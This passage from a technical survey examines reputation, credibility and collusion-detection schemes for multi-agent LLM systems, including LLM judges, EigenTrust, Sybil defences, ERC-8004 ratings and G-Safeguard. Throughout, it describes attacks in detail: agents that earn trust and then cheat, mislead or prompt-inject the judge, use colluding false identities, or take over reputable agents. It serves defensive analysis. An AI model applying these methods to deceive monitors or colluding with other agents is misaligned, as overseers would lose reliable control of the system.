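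The paper's two worked examples, which use the judge, follow yet another rule. The team's reward is −1 in both, but the score of an agent with a contribution of 0.15 rises from 0.4593 to 0.4617. All the numbers fit if the system first subtracts the average contribution (0.2 for five agents) from each agent's contribution and uses a learning rate of about 0.1. Under that rule, an agent that contributes less than average gains score whenever the team fails.

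### Tests with three attackers among five agents

Ebrahimi and colleagues tested teams of two faithful agents and three attackers prompted to introduce subtle errors without giving themselves away. In one layout, six random links, redrawn for each question, connected the agents, and in the other, the agents formed a chain in order of credibility. The agents and the coordinator ran on small open models, and GPT-4o mini was the judge.

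The table gives accuracy with credibility scores and, in brackets, the change in percentage points compared with the same coordinator without scores. The MMLU questions cover mathematics and statistics. The research questions come from real web searches and have no single right answer, so the judge decided what counted as correct.

| Model | Layout | GSM8K | MMLU | Research questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
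| Llama 3.2 (3B) | random | 47.5% (+8) | 35.5% (+15) | 52% (+51) |
| Llama 3.2 (3B) | chain | 43% (+20) | 44% (+16) | 84% (+20) |
| Mistral (7B) | random | 12% (+6) | 21% (+9) | 86% (+14) |
| Mistral (7B) | chain | 13% (+11) | 32% (+6) | 77% (−7) |
| Qwen2.5 (7B) | random | 75.5% (+10.5) | 43% (+25.5) | 59% (+17) |
| Qwen2.5 (7B) | chain | 60% (+10) | 52% (+10) | 90% (+5) |

On MATH, a set of competition problems, Llama gained 7 and 15 points, Mistral 5.5 and 6, and Qwen 9. The only loss was Mistral's on research questions in the chain, but the paper's text describes gains of 6 to 30 points for every model. Llama's gain of 51 points is also odd, because it means the coordinator without scores got about 1% of those questions right, which suggests a more basic failure than being misled by attackers.

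Credibility scoring did less well in other comparisons. On GSM8K, a plain majority vote beat it, even though most of the voters were attackers. The attackers sometimes switched to the right answer during the discussion, and Ebrahimi and colleagues concede that these agents became easier to influence as it went on, whereas a determined attacker would hold its position. On the MMLU questions, accuracy with credibility scoring stayed around 31% with one to four attackers, while the coordinator without scores never exceeded 24%. Guessing gets 25%, since each question has four options.

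When the agents didn't communicate and the system used Shapley values, Llama gained only 3.6 points on GSM8K, 5.75 on MATH and 2 on MMLU. Most of the benefit in the main tests therefore seems to depend on the judge and the coordinator.

### A mistaken or persuaded judge

A reward from outside the team gives the method a trusted reference, so it can work even when attackers outnumber the other agents. But if the reward is wrong, the method updates the scores incorrectly. When Ebrahimi and colleagues replaced the GPT-4o mini judge with Llama 3.2, which was smaller than the Qwen agents it was assessing, accuracy on GSM8K fell by 54%. Llama 3.2 sometimes returned only two contribution scores for a team of five.

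The stronger judge also failed on HumanEval's programming problems. It often gave full marks to code that didn't work, even though it had a reference solution and a set of tests. With credibility scores, the team solved 16% of 50 problems in the chain and 12% with random links. A single Llama agent had solved 32% before communicating with the others. Running the tests would have given a more reliable reward than having a model read them.

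Even with a correct reward, the judge can blame the wrong agent. In one of the paper's worked examples, the right answer was B and the team answered C. The agent that argued for C throughout kept its score of 0.5139, the highest in the team, while two agents that started with B lost about 2% each. The judge traced the error to one of these two, which changed its answer several times. The judge may have been right about that, but it's hard to see why the agent whose answer won should lose nothing.

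The judge reads the agents' messages, so an attacker can write messages to mislead it. The attacker can blame another agent for the mistake, claim credit for a correction, or plant a prompt injection in the discussion. Hiding the scores from the agents makes these attacks harder to refine but doesn't prevent them. Ebrahimi and colleagues didn't test such attacks, and they assumed that the coordinator was trustworthy. A stronger judge might resist better, though they admit that giving it the whole task might then be simpler.

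### Slow decline and the on-off attack

An attacker's reputation falls gradually. Under the printed update rule with η = 0.2, if the attacker's contribution is always 0.3, each round with a reward of −1 multiplies its score by 1 − 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.94. The score takes 12 such rounds to fall below half its original value. Under the rule that fits the worked examples, each of these rounds would lower the score by only 1%, and halving it would take 69 rounds.

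*Trustworthy mobile edge caching* (2026), a study of servers that store data close to phone users, describes the on-off attack, in which a node switches between honest and malicious behaviour and uses the trust from its good phases to do damage in the bad ones. If the attacker above alternates between good and bad rounds, each pair multiplies its score by:

1.06 × 0.94 = 0.9964

An agent that alternates between honest and harmful answers loses 0.36% of its score per pair of rounds, so it can do harm in more than 190 rounds before its score halves. If it attacks in no more than 48% of rounds, its score doesn't fall over time. Giving older answers less weight doesn't solve this. With a forgetting factor λ of 0.9, an alternating agent's beta score settles between 0.48 and 0.52, about the same as a newcomer's. The 20-query record that He and colleagues keep for each agent has a similar weakness.

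These figures also hold only if every attack makes the team fail. If the attacker lies and the team still finds the right answer, the reward is positive, and the attacker's score rises if the judge credits it with any influence.

One countermeasure is to let trust fall faster than it rises. *MiniRep* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) keeps a running average of each agent's recent quality that moves 30% of the way towards a worse result but only 8% of the way towards a better one. For an agent that alternates between perfect and worthless answers, this average settles between 0.16 and 0.22. The method also penalizes honest agents that make mistakes, so an agent that is right 90% of the time averages only about 0.71.

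Zhang and colleagues also tested several reputation methods on agents that behave well for 30 tasks and attack in all of the next 70. They call this on-off too, although the attackers never go back to behaving well. Ten agents, three of them compromised, wrote programs for the HumanEval Pro benchmark. When the attackers ran on the strongest models, the share of tasks solved fell from 83% to 45% with a majority vote and from 77% to 51% with TrueSkill, a rating system from online games, but only from 79% to 75% with the beta score without forgetting.

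The beta score probably did so well because of the test's design. After a warm-up period, it kept the seven agents with the highest scores and dropped the other three. There were exactly three attackers, so their scores only had to fall below everyone else's. For example, an agent with 30 perfect answers drops below another agent with a score of 0.75 after giving ten bad ones. The verdicts came from a small model that Zhang and colleagues had trained on the same types of attack, and the agents did not exchange messages.

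The paper's own method, MiniRep, also checks the current answer before counting it, and gives less weight to one that looks wrong or suspicious, however good the agent's record. In the same test it solved 81% of the tasks. Over eight tests with attackers that first built up trust, it beat the best alternative five times, tied twice and lost once, and the difference was never more than three points.

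MiniRep's advantage was larger on MATH, where it averaged 62.0% under attack, compared with 54.4% for the beta score. Without an attack, the figures were 66.8% and 55.3%, so MiniRep dropped 4.8 points under attack and the beta score only 0.9. Most of MiniRep's lead seems to come from choosing better answers in general. On the programming tasks, its detector flagged only about one in ten malicious answers.

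### One reputation or one for each skill

Keeping a separate reputation for each skill spreads the evidence thinly. The compromise from the previous section, borrowing evidence from related skills at a discount, helps only under certain conditions. Xia and Wang explored them in a simulation with 12 agents and four skills:

- If the agents have similar abilities, a single score for each is enough.
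- If their abilities differ widely and each has attempted many tasks in every skill, separate scores work well without borrowing.
- If their abilities differ widely but the records are thin, borrowing helps, provided that agents good at one skill tend to be good at the other.

In the simulation, when the agents were very different and had tried each skill once, the chosen agent fell short of the best one by an average of 0.107 (on a scale of 0 to 1) with borrowing between skills and 0.176 without it. When the skills were unrelated, borrowing at a fixed discount made the choice worse.

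To check this on real agents, Xia and Wang used published results from AppWorld, a benchmark in which agents carry out tasks in simulated apps. Fourteen agents had each attempted the same 168 tasks, which Xia and Wang sorted by main app into seven skills. The average score was 0.743 when every task went to the agent with the best overall record, and 0.784 when each task went to the best agent for its main app. The best agents for phone, payment and music tasks were all different.

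That gain is probably too high. The test picks the best agent for each app using the same results that it then uses to score the choice, so the gain can never be negative, and luck inflates it when there are few attempts. The gain was indeed larger with fewer attempts. When Xia and Wang split the tasks by difficulty, leaving 9 to 12 attempts per agent and app, it rose to between 0.059 and 0.089. On a harder set with about 48 attempts each, it shrank to 0.010. They attribute the differences to how closely the skills are related, but chance could produce a similar pattern. Choosing the agents on one half of the tasks and scoring them on the other would help show which explanation is right.

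If an agent has a single score, an attacker can earn trust on easy tasks and exploit it on important ones. With a separate score for each skill, an agent caught lying in one keeps its reputation in the others and has a clean record in any skill it hasn't tried. Borrowing fixes some of these problems but allows the one-success attack from the previous section.

Xia and Wang ran that attack on note-taking and phone tasks, where borrowing evidence looked reasonable because honest agents' results in the two skills had a correlation of 0.86. The attacker had a perfect record in note-taking and no record in phone tasks. Basing the discount on the measured correlation did not stop the attack, because the correlation was real. Capping the amount of borrowed evidence also failed.

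The only defense that worked was refusing to borrow reputation from other skills for agents with no record in the target skill. To get past that rule by deliberately failing one phone task, the attacker needed 64 successes in note-taking. After two deliberate failures, 64 successes were no longer enough, but by the study's formula 128 would be. The rule forces the attacker to complete more easy tasks, which matters little if those tasks take almost no effort.

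### Newcomers without a record

Every system has to give a new agent a starting score. The beta score and credibility scoring both start at 0.5, so any agent whose score has dropped below that gains by leaving and returning under a new name. Jøsang and Ismail avoid the problem by assuming agents can't change identity. That is realistic when one owner runs the whole network, but not in an open network, where an attacker may also register many false identities at once.

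A low starting score makes taking a new name less attractive. Zhang and colleagues start an agent's long-term quality at 0.30 and give that value the weight of 12 answers. A newcomer then needs 12 perfect answers to reach 0.65, whereas one perfect answer raises a beta score from 0.5 to 0.67. The low start also holds down the scores of honest newcomers, so the network takes longer to benefit from a better agent.

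How a system uses reputation scores matters as much as the scores agents start with. *Reputation as Community Memory for the Agentic Web* (2026) compares two ways of choosing agents. One chooses them in proportion to their scores, and the other is a strict filter that accepts only agents with a score of at least 0.5 and a minimum amount of evidence. The filter never chooses newcomers, so they can't build a record unless someone gives them trial tasks. Choosing in proportion to scores gives newcomers a chance of being chosen, but it gives returning attackers the same chance.

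### Compromise of an agent with a good record

An attacker can pass trial tasks with known answers, though they seem a sensible way to start. In *Don't Trust Stubborn Neighbors*, Abedini, Mavali and colleagues (2026) gave agents ten warm-up questions and set each agent's trust score to the square of its accuracy, so an agent that got 80% right scored 0.64. They attached this score to the agent's messages and instructed the other agents to favour highly trusted speakers.

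The test used questions that all the sound agents got right when no attacker was present. The attack success rate (ASR) is the share of sound agents that started with the right answer and ended with a wrong one. The warm-up worked well against a single attacker that gave wrong answers from the start, reducing the ASR for GPT-OSS-120B from 9% to 2%. The table shows the results when the attacker knew which questions were the warm-up and answered them correctly.

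| Model | No trust scores | Trust frozen after warm-up | Warm-up and later checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B | 9% | 95% | 15% |
| GPT-5 mini | 19% | 83% | 35% |
| Qwen3-235B | 22% | 61% | 8% |
| Ministral-3-14B | 49% | 78% | 36% |
| MiniMax-M2.5 | 10% | 46% | 17% |

Frozen trust scores gave worse results than no trust scores with every model, because the attacker had earned a perfect score and the other agents deferred to it. For the last column, Abedini and colleagues kept checking answers to a random 20% of the questions and adjusted the trust scores each time. This undid most of the damage, though the ASR for three of the five models stayed higher than without trust scores. The checks also require known answers to a fifth of the questions, which an operator will rarely have in real work.

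An attacker can take over an agent that already has a good reputation instead of building one. A prompt injection or a poisoned memory changes how the agent behaves but leaves its name and score unchanged. The better the agent's record, the more weight its first false answers carry and the longer its score takes to fall. An ordinary software update causes a milder version of this problem, because the record then comes from a model that is no longer running.

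Jøsang and Ismail describe reputation as an asset that its owner can exploit for gain, and give the example of three men who tried to sell a fake painting on eBay for $135,805. Two of them had good ratings, partly from honest sales and partly from praising each other. Their formula can partly defend against this by giving more weight to verdicts on valuable transactions, so that a string of trivial successes earns little trust. In an agent network, someone would have to decide in advance which tasks are important. The weighting also doesn't protect against an attacker who takes over an agent that has already proved itself on those tasks.

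## Spreading trust through ratings, and attackers with many false identities

When nobody checks the answers, an agent that meets a stranger can still ask other agents about it. But some of those agents may be compromised or belong to the same attacker as the stranger. One remedy is to give more weight to ratings from trusted agents. Each agent's trust score then depends on its raters' scores, which depend on the scores of their own raters. EigenTrust, a method from 2003, resolves this circularity by recalculating all the scores until they stop changing.

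### How EigenTrust spreads trust

Kamvar, Schlosser and Garcia-Molina, in *The EigenTrust Algorithm for Reputation Management in P2P Networks*, designed the method for file-sharing networks, where attackers were passing off fake or infected files as real ones. Each agent i keeps a balance s_ij for every agent j it has dealt with, equal to the number of good dealings minus the number of bad ones. It then turns the balances into shares:

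c_ij = max(s_ij, 0) / (sum of max(s_ik, 0) over all agents k)

If an agent has balances of 8, 2 and −5 for three others, it gives them shares of 0.8, 0.2 and 0. Each agent's shares add up to one, so an attacker can't gain influence by giving very high ratings. This method also loses some differences between agents. The agent with a balance of −5 gets the same zero as a stranger, and an agent with 60 good dealings and 40 bad ones gets the same share as one with 20 good dealings and no bad ones, because both have a balance of 20.

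Next, every agent passes its trust on to the agents it rates, in proportion to these shares. After one pass, the trust in agent k is:

new t_k = c_1k t_1 + c_2k t_2 + … + c_nk t_n

The calculation repeats this multiplication until the scores settle, which took fewer than ten passes in a simulation with 1,000 participants. An agent's final score can also be read as the share of time a walker would spend at that agent while following ratings at random.

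A walker that enters a group of agents who rate only one another never gets out. EigenTrust therefore reserves a share a of all trust for agents that the operator trusts in advance:

new t_k = (1 − a) × (c_1k t_1 + … + c_nk t_n) + a × p_k

Here p_k is agent k's part of the reserved share, which is zero unless k was trusted in advance. At each step, the walker now jumps back with probability a to an agent trusted in advance. Agents that rate nobody also pass their trust to these agents.

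Suppose A and B are sound, while X and Y belong to an attacker. A gives 0.8 of its trust to B and 0.2 to X, perhaps because X has done some honest work for it. B gives all of its trust to A, and X and Y rate only each other. Without reserved trust, A loses a fifth of its trust to X in every pass and none of it comes back. If each agent starts with 25% of the total trust, A and B together hold 40% after two passes and about 5% after twenty, and their share continues to fall toward zero.

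With 20% reserved and split equally between A and B, the scores settle where:

t_A = 0.8 t_B + 0.1
t_B = 0.8 × 0.8 t_A + 0.1
t_X = 0.8 × (0.2 t_A + t_Y)
t_Y = 0.8 t_X

The solution is 36.9% for A, 33.6% for B, 16.4% for X and 13.1% for Y, so the colluders hold 29.5%. The walker explains this total. It enters the colluders' group in 0.8 × 0.2 × 36.9% = 5.9% of its steps and then stays for five steps on average, because it has a one-in-five chance of jumping out at each step. As a formula:

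colluders' total = ((1 − a) / a) × (share A gives X) × t_A = 4 × 0.2 × 0.369 = 0.295

The number of colluders doesn't appear in the formula. If the attacker adds a thousand identities that rate only one another and X, the colluders still share 29.5% in total. The total changes only if A changes its rating of X. The colluders get 17% if A gives X a share of 0.1, and 9% if A gives it 0.05.

The second identity still helps the attacker. If X were alone and rated nobody, its trust would flow back to A and B, and its score would be only 7.7%. With Y returning its trust, X's score rises to 16.4%. Additional identities can also try to earn ratings from A by doing honest work.

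Kamvar and colleagues report that EigenTrust reduced bad downloads in simulations even when up to 70% of the participants formed a malicious group. They stress that agents trusted in advance must not belong to such a group, and suggest choosing very few, such as the network's designers. In the example, an attacker who takes over B and makes it give all its trust to X controls 90% of the trust, leaving A with 10%. This weakness is serious for language-model agents because a prompt injection can reach an operator's own agents too.

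### False identities, praise and complaints

John Douceur, who described the Sybil attack in 2002, argued that a network can't reliably keep out false identities unless a central authority vouches for the real ones, except under unrealistic assumptions about everyone's resources. Open networks of agents usually have no such authority.

The attacker can use the false identities for what the survey *Trust and Reputation in Data Sharing* (2025) calls collusive boosting and collusive slandering. Boosting is false praise, as when two identities rate each other highly. Slandering is making false complaints about a sound agent. If a system simply averages ratings, the two are equally easy. Nine ratings of 100 give an agent an average of 100, and nine zeros from false identities bring it down to 50. The attacker can then abandon the identities that complained and keep the ones it praised.

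EigenTrust gives complaints much less power. A negative balance counts as zero, so a false identity that complains about B only withholds trust it would not have given B anyway. Only an agent that is already trusted can lower another agent's score by withdrawing trust from it. The same rule weakens honest warnings, because an agent that discovers an attacker can withdraw its own trust but can't cancel the trust the attacker gets from others.

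Whitewashing means returning under a new name to escape a bad record. Kamvar and colleagues remove the incentive by giving a score of zero to any unrated agent that nobody trusts in advance. Honest newcomers then have to find someone willing to deal with an agent whose score is zero.

Some systems try to make new identities harder to create. Jonathan Traupman, a computer scientist then at Berkeley, mentions requiring some computation for each new account or making the user solve a CAPTCHA, a puzzle meant to be hard for programs. A CAPTCHA doesn't help in a network where all the honest participants are programs too. Requiring computation can work, but the task has to be small enough for honest newcomers to complete, and an attacker with more money can buy the computing power to complete it many times.

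### Why some scores can't resist false identities

Cheng and Friedman (2005), in *Sybilproof reputation mechanisms*, proved that no symmetric reputation function resists Sybil attacks. A function is symmetric if its scores depend only on the pattern of ratings, not on the agents' names. A plain average is symmetric, and so is EigenTrust if it divides the reserved share equally among all agents.

In the proof, the attacker copies the whole network. Suppose B has the highest score and the attacker's agent has a lower one. The attacker creates a false identity for every agent and gives these identities the same ratings of one another as the originals. The false B then has the same position in the copy as the real B has in the original, so a symmetric function must give them the same score. The attacker now owns an agent that ties for first place without having done any useful work. The argument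 assumes that identities are free and that the attacker can see the ratings, but real attacks rarely need to copy everything.

The result doesn't apply to a function that measures trust from a chosen starting point, because the attacker can copy an agent but can't make the measurement start from the copy. One such function is maximum flow, which treats each link as a pipe with its capacity set by a rating, and calculates how much could flow from the starting agent to the agent being evaluated.

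In the example with A, B, X and Y, suppose B wants to know how much to trust X. The pipe from B to A has a capacity of 1 and the pipe from A to X has a capacity of 0.2, so at most 0.2 can flow from B to X. The attacker can add any number of identities and connect them with pipes of any size, but everything that reaches them must pass through the pipe from A to X, so X scores 0.2 with or without them. In EigenTrust, by contrast, X's score rose from 7.7% to 16.4% when Y joined, even with a reserved share.

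The limit applies to each identity separately. If B calculates a new flow for each of a thousand identities behind X, each can score 0.2, and a vote that adds up their scores would give the attacker 200 units of influence. To prevent this, the system has to calculate a single flow to all the voters at once, so that the identities behind X share the 0.2 limit. Maximum flow also gives every starting agent its own set of scores, so there is no single public reputation to publish. A new starting agent with no links can't rate anyone.

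### SybilGuard and the scarcity of links

SybilGuard, which Haifeng Yu and colleagues published in 2006, uses the same bottleneck to decide which identities to accept. It was designed for social networks in which a link means that two people know each other. An attacker can quickly create a million identities and link them together, but each link to an honest user requires deceiving a real person. Even a large group of false identities is therefore connected to the honest users by only a few links, known as attack edges.

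In SybilGuard, an honest user and a newcomer each send long random walks through the network, and the user accepts the newcomer if their walks intersect. Walks that begin in the honest region seldom cross the few attack edges, the links between honest users and false identities, so two honest users' walks usually intersect. Walks from false identities can reach the honest region only through those edges. SybilGuard fixes in advance how each node forwards a walk arriving on a given link, so all walks that enter over one attack edge follow the same path, and creating more identities doesn't give the attacker more paths.

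The number of false identities accepted depends on the number of attack edges. With n honest users, SybilGuard accepts up to about √n × log n false identities per attack edge. Its 2008 successor, SybilLimit, uses many shorter walks and reduces this to the order of log n, or about 10 to 30 in a network of a million users. A later method calculates one maximum flow to all voters and allows only about one false vote per attack edge.

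All these limits stop being useful if attack edges are common. At 10 to 30 false identities per edge, 100 edges let in up to 3,000, and 10,000 edges let in up to 300,000. People make friends slowly, but an agent may deal with hundreds of strangers in a day. If every completed task or payment counts as a link, an attacker can collect attack edges by offering a cheap service that works. A persuasive message may also lead an agent to vouch for a stranger.

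The methods also require the honest region to be well connected. If a small company's agents deal mostly with one another, walks from outside rarely reach them, and they look much like a region of false identities. Loosening the test to admit them would also admit attackers.

### ERC-8004 and its suspect ratings

Agent ratings are open to everyone on some public blockchains, which are shared ledgers that participants can add to but not rewrite. The ERC-8004 standard, launched on the Ethereum blockchain in January 2026, sets up three registries: one for agents' identities, one for ratings, and one meant for independent checks of agents' work. *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?* (Xiong, Li and colleagues, 2026) collected all the registrations and ratings up to 13 May on Ethereum and two other blockchains, BNB Smart Chain and Base. It found about 173,000 agents and 155,000 ratings, but no working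 registry of independent checks.

Any account can rate an agent except those of its owner and operators, who can get around this by opening another account. Reviewers don't have to show that they used the agent, and between 98.7% and 100% of ratings on each blockchain came without evidence of a payment or a task. The standard doesn't set a rating scale, so some reviewers use 0 to 5, some use 0 to 100, and some enter an agent's revenue in dollars.

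The registry's built-in summary is a plain average, and a single rating can move it anywhere. To take an agent with n ratings and an average of m to a target τ, the attacker submits one rating of:

(n + 1) × τ − n × m

The most-rated agent had 1,552 ratings averaging 99.9, and one rating of about −155,000 would have brought its average down to zero. Capping ratings at 100 prevents this, but an attacker can still raise an agent's average from m to τ by adding n × (τ − m) / (100 − τ) ratings of 100, where n is the number of ratings the agent already has. For example, an agent with four ratings averaging 85 reaches 90 with two more, and the median agent on each blockchain needed only one.

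Every new account needs funds to pay the blockchain's fees, so Xiong and colleagues looked for suspect reviewers by finding which account first funded each one. They followed each chain of funders back to its origin and flagged reviewers that shared an origin. They did not count smart contracts (programs that run on the blockchain) as common funders, because these often serve many unrelated people.

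| | Ethereum | BNB Smart Chain | Base |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ratings | 3,058 | 29,444 | 122,798 |
| Reviewers | 618 | 76 | 3,073 |
| Suspect reviewers | 73.5% | 59.2% | 90.6% |
| Ratings from suspects | 41.4% | 96.3% | 92.6% |
| Rated agents with suspect ratings | 26.4% | 81.4% | 96.2% |
| Rated agents with only suspect ratings | 15.8% | 77.9% | 86.8% |
| Median cost of one rating | $0.055 | $0.0042 | $0.0027 |

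Sharing a funder doesn't prove collusion, because an exchange or a platform can be the first to fund many unrelated customers. But members of the largest groups went through long lists of agents, giving the same scores with the same labels, which looks more like an automated script than independent reviews. Checking for shared funders can also miss attackers, since a careful one would fund each account from a different source.

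The suspects' aims are less clear. On Ethereum, agents with both suspect and other ratings scored a median of 11 points higher with the suspect ratings than without them, which fits false praise. On BNB Smart Chain, they scored 9.1 points lower. That could be slander, but most ratings there were between 70 and 80, so scripts giving middling scores could have had the same effect. Many registered agents were also little more than placeholders. Only 3% on Ethereum, 4% on BNB Smart Chain and 15% on Base had a valid description that listed a service. The high share of suspect ratings may partly reflect how little real business there was to rate.

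The attack costs little compared with what it could earn. On Base, the median agent had received $0.70 in payments, 259 times the cost of a rating. Xiong and colleagues recommend using the median of the ratings, limiting the influence of each funder, and tying each rating to a payment. Using the median alone would not help much. An attacker would have to supply about half of an agent's ratings, but agents had between two and seven ratings on average, so a few extra accounts would be enough. The standard warns against unfiltered averages and leaves it to others to build systems that rate the reviewers, but none had yet emerged.

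### Payments in place of ratings

Faking a payment costs more than faking an opinion, at least when the money goes to somebody else. *Anduin* (Ramji, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) built ratings entirely from payments that agents had already made. Its data covers 66 million payments over 157 days through x402, a system that lets an agent pay for a web service as part of the request. The payments totaled $6.1 million, with a median of one cent.

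Anduin rates a provider from the point of view of one buyer. If buyer A has paid provider P but never used provider Q, and buyer B has paid both, trust flows from A to Q through P and B. The capacity of each link is the amount paid over it, and Q's rating is the maximum flow from A to Q.

An attacker who owns Q can create false buyers, have them pay Q any amount, and lose only the fees. But to connect these buyers to the real one, the attacker must have them pay P, and it doesn't get that money back. Ramji and colleagues prove that Q's rating can't exceed the total the attacker has paid to outside providers, however many identities the attacker creates.

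Strict maximum flow ranked providers poorly. All the flow has to leave through the first buyer's own payments, so many providers reached the same limit, and the top rating was a tie for 78% of buyers. Ramji and colleagues tested two looser versions. In their example, the first buyer has paid P $4, a second buyer has paid P and Q $8 each, and a third has paid them $1 each. Strict flow gives Q a rating of 4. The "sum" version lets each of the other buyers use the full $4 separately, which gives 4 + 1 = 5. The "amplified" version pools these $4 allowances, so the second buyer can use all $8, and the rating is 8. The proof covers all three versions.

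The tests used 813 buyers who later paid a provider that was new to them. The table shows how often each method ranked that provider first among an average of about 380 candidates. It also shows the minimum an attacker would have to spend to reach a given position on all 813 buyers' lists.

| Rating method | Right provider first | Cost of first place | Cost of top 25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of buyers | 3.7% | $217,539 | $310 |
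| Number of buyers with a provider in common | 23.2% | $358 | $50 |
| Maximum flow | 4.8% | $4,673 | $898 |
| Sum | 20.0% | $4,330 | $494 |
| Amplified | 22.8% | $8,259 | $554 |

The amplified version was about as accurate as counting buyers with a provider in common, and manipulating it to reach first place cost 23 times as much. Counting all buyers looks safest in the third column only because an attacker would need millions of fake payments to overtake the most popular provider, while getting into the top ten cost just $848.

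The amplified version costs $8,259, or about $10 for each of the 813 buyers, which is 20% of what they had spent. The most valuable target is the biggest buyer, which had spent $12,612, but an attacker could take first place on its list for $291, or 2.3% of that spending. The attacker also receives the services it pays the outside providers for, so its real cost is lower if it can use them.

The proof assumes that the attacker controls no provider the buyer already uses, and that no honest buyer has paid the attacker's provider. These conditions matter more than the prices. Real attackers can break both by earning a good record before they cheat or by taking over a provider that already has one. In either case, the payments behind the rating are genuine, and the attacker may even have profited from them.

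The accuracy measure is also limited because it tests only whether a method predicted where a buyer would spend money next, not whether the provider did good work. If a buyer chose a compromised provider because it was popular, predicting that choice would still count as correct.

### Cliques that call and vote for one another

Payments leave out whether the work was any good, and some ranking systems add that information. AgentRank-UC, which Krishanamachari and Rajesh (2025), in *Internet 3.0*, propose for marketplaces of agents, calculates two scores in the same way as EigenTrust. One spreads trust according to how often agents call one another, and the other according to how well the calls went. The final rank combines them:

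rank = usage^p × competence^(1 − p), rescaled so that all ranks add up to one

In a simulation with 100 agents, a clique of 5 to 10 mediocre agents called one another repeatedly to look popular. Ranking by usage alone gave the clique 14% to 17% of the total rank, depending on the type of task. Ranking by competence alone gave it 8% to 9%, and AgentRank-UC, which combines usage and competence, gave it 11% to 12%. The combination therefore limited the clique better than usage alone but worse than competence alone. The simulation based the result of each call on the agents' true abilities, and the clique inflated only the number of its calls. The test therefore doesn't cover callers that report false successes, which Krishanamachari and Rajesh list among the threats.

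Unless the operator chooses otherwise, AgentRank-UC divides the reserved share equally among all agents, including false ones, so the number of identities matters again. If the reserved 20% in the earlier example went equally to everyone, X and Y would hold 65% of the trust instead of 29.5%. With eight false identities the attacker would hold 86%, and with a hundred it would hold 98.6%. Krishanamachari and Rajesh prove a loose limit on a clique's share of usage. With 20% reserved and a tenth of all identities in the clique, the limit is 82% of usage.

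They also suggest that the marketplace reserve more trust for verified agents, let new identities gain influence only gradually, and audit between 1% and 5% of the reports. Reserving trust for verified agents brings back a central authority that vouches for identities, which open networks were meant to avoid.

Other systems look for collusion directly in the voting record. In Fortytwo, a network that Larin, Naumenko and colleagues (2025), in *Fortytwo*, describe, agents answer a question and then compare one another's answers in pairs. New agents first have to pass test questions, so every false identity costs some computation. The system also records how often agent i ranks agent j's answer in the top half. With 35 agents and random rankings, this would happen in about 51% of rounds. If the share c is more than 1.2 times that figure, or about 62%, the system multiplies the weight by:

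exp(−λ × (c − 0.62)), with λ typically between 10 and 20

With a λ of 10, the rule cuts the weight to about 2% for two colluders that always support each other, but it applies no penalty if they support each other in only 60% of rounds. It can also penalize honest agents for agreeing about quality. If agent j is so good that sound agents rank it in the top half 90% of the time, the formula cuts the weight to about 6%. Comparing each agent's votes with everyone else's votes on the same answers would avoid some of these false alarms, unless the colluders cast most of the votes.

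Larin and colleagues tested the whole network with some agents ranking answers at random or with hostile intent. Performance stayed above 70% when up to 30% of agents behaved this way. They write that reputation weights let the network exceed the classical limit for fault-tolerant voting, which is one third faulty agents, but the 30% they report for usable performance is below that limit.

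## Classifying agents from the graph of their messages

Ratings and votes can be dishonest, so some detectors ignore them and examine what the agents write while they work. The best known is G-Safeguard, which Wang and colleagues published in 2025. After each round, it uses the record of who sent what to whom to estimate the probability that each agent is compromised. It then cuts the suspected agents' outgoing links. The method needs a log of every message, so it suits networks with a single owner.

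### How G-Safeguard scores an agent

G-Safeguard first represents each agent's node by an embedding, a list of numbers computed from everything the agent has written so far. It represents each link by merging the embeddings of all the messages sent along it. The merging ignores order, so a good message followed by a bad one gives the same result as the reverse.

A graph neural network then updates each node's list, using the lists of the agents that send it messages:

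new h_i = COMBINE(h_i, AGGREGATE of ψ(h_j, e_ji) over every agent j with a link to i)

Here h_i is the list for agent i, and e_ji is the list for the link from j to i. The function ψ merges a sender's list with the link's list, AGGREGATE merges the results for all senders into one list, and COMBINE merges that list with the agent's own. Training sets the weights inside these functions.

After one update, a node's list reflects the agents that write to it directly. After two, it also reflects the agents that write to those agents. The same weights apply to every agent, so a detector trained on networks of eight agents can run unchanged on networks of eighty.

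Finally, a classifier turns each updated list into a probability p between 0 and 1. Training adjusts all the weights to reduce the following loss, averaged over agents and rounds:

loss = −[y × log p + (1 − y) × log(1 − p)]

The label y is 1 for an attacker and 0 for any other agent. An attacker assigned a probability of 0.5 adds 0.69 to the loss, while one assigned 0.01 adds 4.6, so confident mistakes increase the training loss most.

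The labels come from simulated conversations in which the experimenters chose the attackers. Wang and colleagues combined exam questions with random graphs that contained between 20% and 100% of the possible links, and sampled 800 combinations. All the agents ran on GPT-4o-mini. For tool attacks, Wang and colleagues picked hidden instructions that had failed when given to GPT-4o-mini directly, so any harm had to come from the attacker passing the instruction on.

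### One update in the eight-agent example

In the example from the first section, agents 6, 7 and 8 push the wrong answer C, and agent 4 later gives in. Suppose the detector runs after the first answers, before agent 4 switches. To keep the arithmetic short, let each agent's list be a single invented number for how hard its message presses the others to agree. It is 0.2 for agents 1 to 5, 0.9 for agents 6 and 7, and 0.5 for agent 8. (Real embeddings have hundreds of numbers, none with such a plain meaning.)

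Agent 6 receives messages from the seven other agents, whose average is:

(5 × 0.2 + 0.9 + 0.5) / 7 = 0.34

Suppose the network has learned to double an agent's own number and subtract the average of its senders. Agent 6's new number is then 2 × 0.9 − 0.34 = 1.46. If the classifier has learned to compare this with 0.7, the probability is:

p = 1 / (1 + exp(−3 × (1.46 − 0.7))) = 0.91

The same calculation gives 0.91 for agent 7, 0.43 for agent 8 and 0.10 for the other five. With a threshold of 0.5, the detector catches agents 6 and 7 but misses agent 8, whose messages were less forceful.

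The links between agents contribute little here. In a complete layout, every agent receives messages from all the others, so the update only compares each agent with the rest. In a one-way chain, an agent's position matters more, but the first agent receives no messages, so its score depends entirely on what it writes. An attacker there can mislead every agent downstream.

### Edge pruning and its side effects

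Before the next round, G-Safeguard removes every outgoing link of a flagged agent, which is called edge pruning. The other agents no longer see the flagged agent's messages, though it can still read theirs.

In the example, agent 4 now receives arguments for C only from agent 8. If it stays with B, B wins by four votes to three. If agent 8 persuades it, C wins by four to three, because agents 6 and 7 can still vote without their links. To prevent this, the operator would also have to exclude flagged agents from the vote, which would leave B ahead by three to two.

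Pruning an uncompromised agent can do more damage than missing a compromised one, especially in a star network, where all messages pass through the centre. Miao and colleagues saw this happen with their own detector, BlindGuard, which wrongly flagged the centre agent and cut its outgoing links. The other agents could no longer receive one another's messages.

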